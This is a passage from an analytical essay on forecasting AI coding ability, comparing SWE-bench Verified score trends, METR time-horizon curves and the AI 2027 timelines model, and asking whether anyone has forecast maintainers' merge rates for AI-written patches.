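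SWE-bench Verified scores show a similar change. The best score rose from 62.2% at the end of 2024 (log-odds of 0.50) to 80.9% at the end of 2025 (1.44) and 97.0% by September 2026 (3.48). The log-odds rose by 0.9 in 2025 and by 2.0 in the next eight months. At the 2025 pace, the score in September would have been about 89%.

Some of that jump may not be real progress. The three scores come from different harnesses, and near 100% a few tasks can change the log-odds a lot. If an AI model knew the answers to ten more tasks from its training data, its score would rise from 95% to 97%, and its log-odds would rise by 0.5.

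Other errors come from the choice of what to forecast. Pimpale and colleagues' simple-harness forecast covered agents whose disadvantage was about to shrink. For AI 2027 and the survey, much of the apparent error depends on whether the baseline and the outcome both come from single attempts.

The shape of the curve has mattered most for long forecasts. AI 2027's authors also had a timelines model, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. At the end of 2025, METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from that model that matched the scenario's speed. (It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the path that the authors had originally published, which contained an error.)

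By the end of 2026, the same typical path reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours. If Todd's 6 hours is roughly right, the path will be about 20 times too high. The path assumes that the scenario's timing is correct, so it was not an unconditional prediction. But it shows how a curve can match the data closely for a year and be wrong by more than four doublings a year later.

### Has anyone forecast merge rates?

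None of these forecasts concerns the share of patches that maintainers would merge. No published forecast of that share seems to have been checked against a later result. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) provides a starting point for such a forecast, but nobody has repeated the study with newer AI models.

A few predictions are close to being forecasts of merge rates. Entropic Thoughts argued that merge rates had been flat, which would imply a low forecast if that continued. Swyx predicted that scores on FrontierCode Main would pass 80% by mid-2027, but those are mergeability scores, not merge rates, and the date hasn't arrived. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a new survey on benchmark scores, revenue, the speed-up from AI and public opinion.

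Past forecasts of test scores and time horizons are therefore only indirect evidence of how well people could forecast mergeable code. The errors could even go in opposite directions. The seven-month doubling trend underestimated progress on METR's own tasks, while Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's chart have overestimated progress on real research work inside OpenAI.

An accurate forecast of the test pass rate would also leave most of the uncertainty about the merge rate. At the end of 2025, the best AI model passed about 81% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the median survey forecast was 88%. If maintainers accepted 39% of passing patches, as in METR's study, the merge rate would be 32% using the actual score and 34% using the forecast. If they instead accepted 68%, the rate for golden patches, the merge rate would be 55% using the actual score. The 7-point forecast error therefore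 changes the estimated merge rate by about 3 points, while the difference in acceptance rates changes it by 23.
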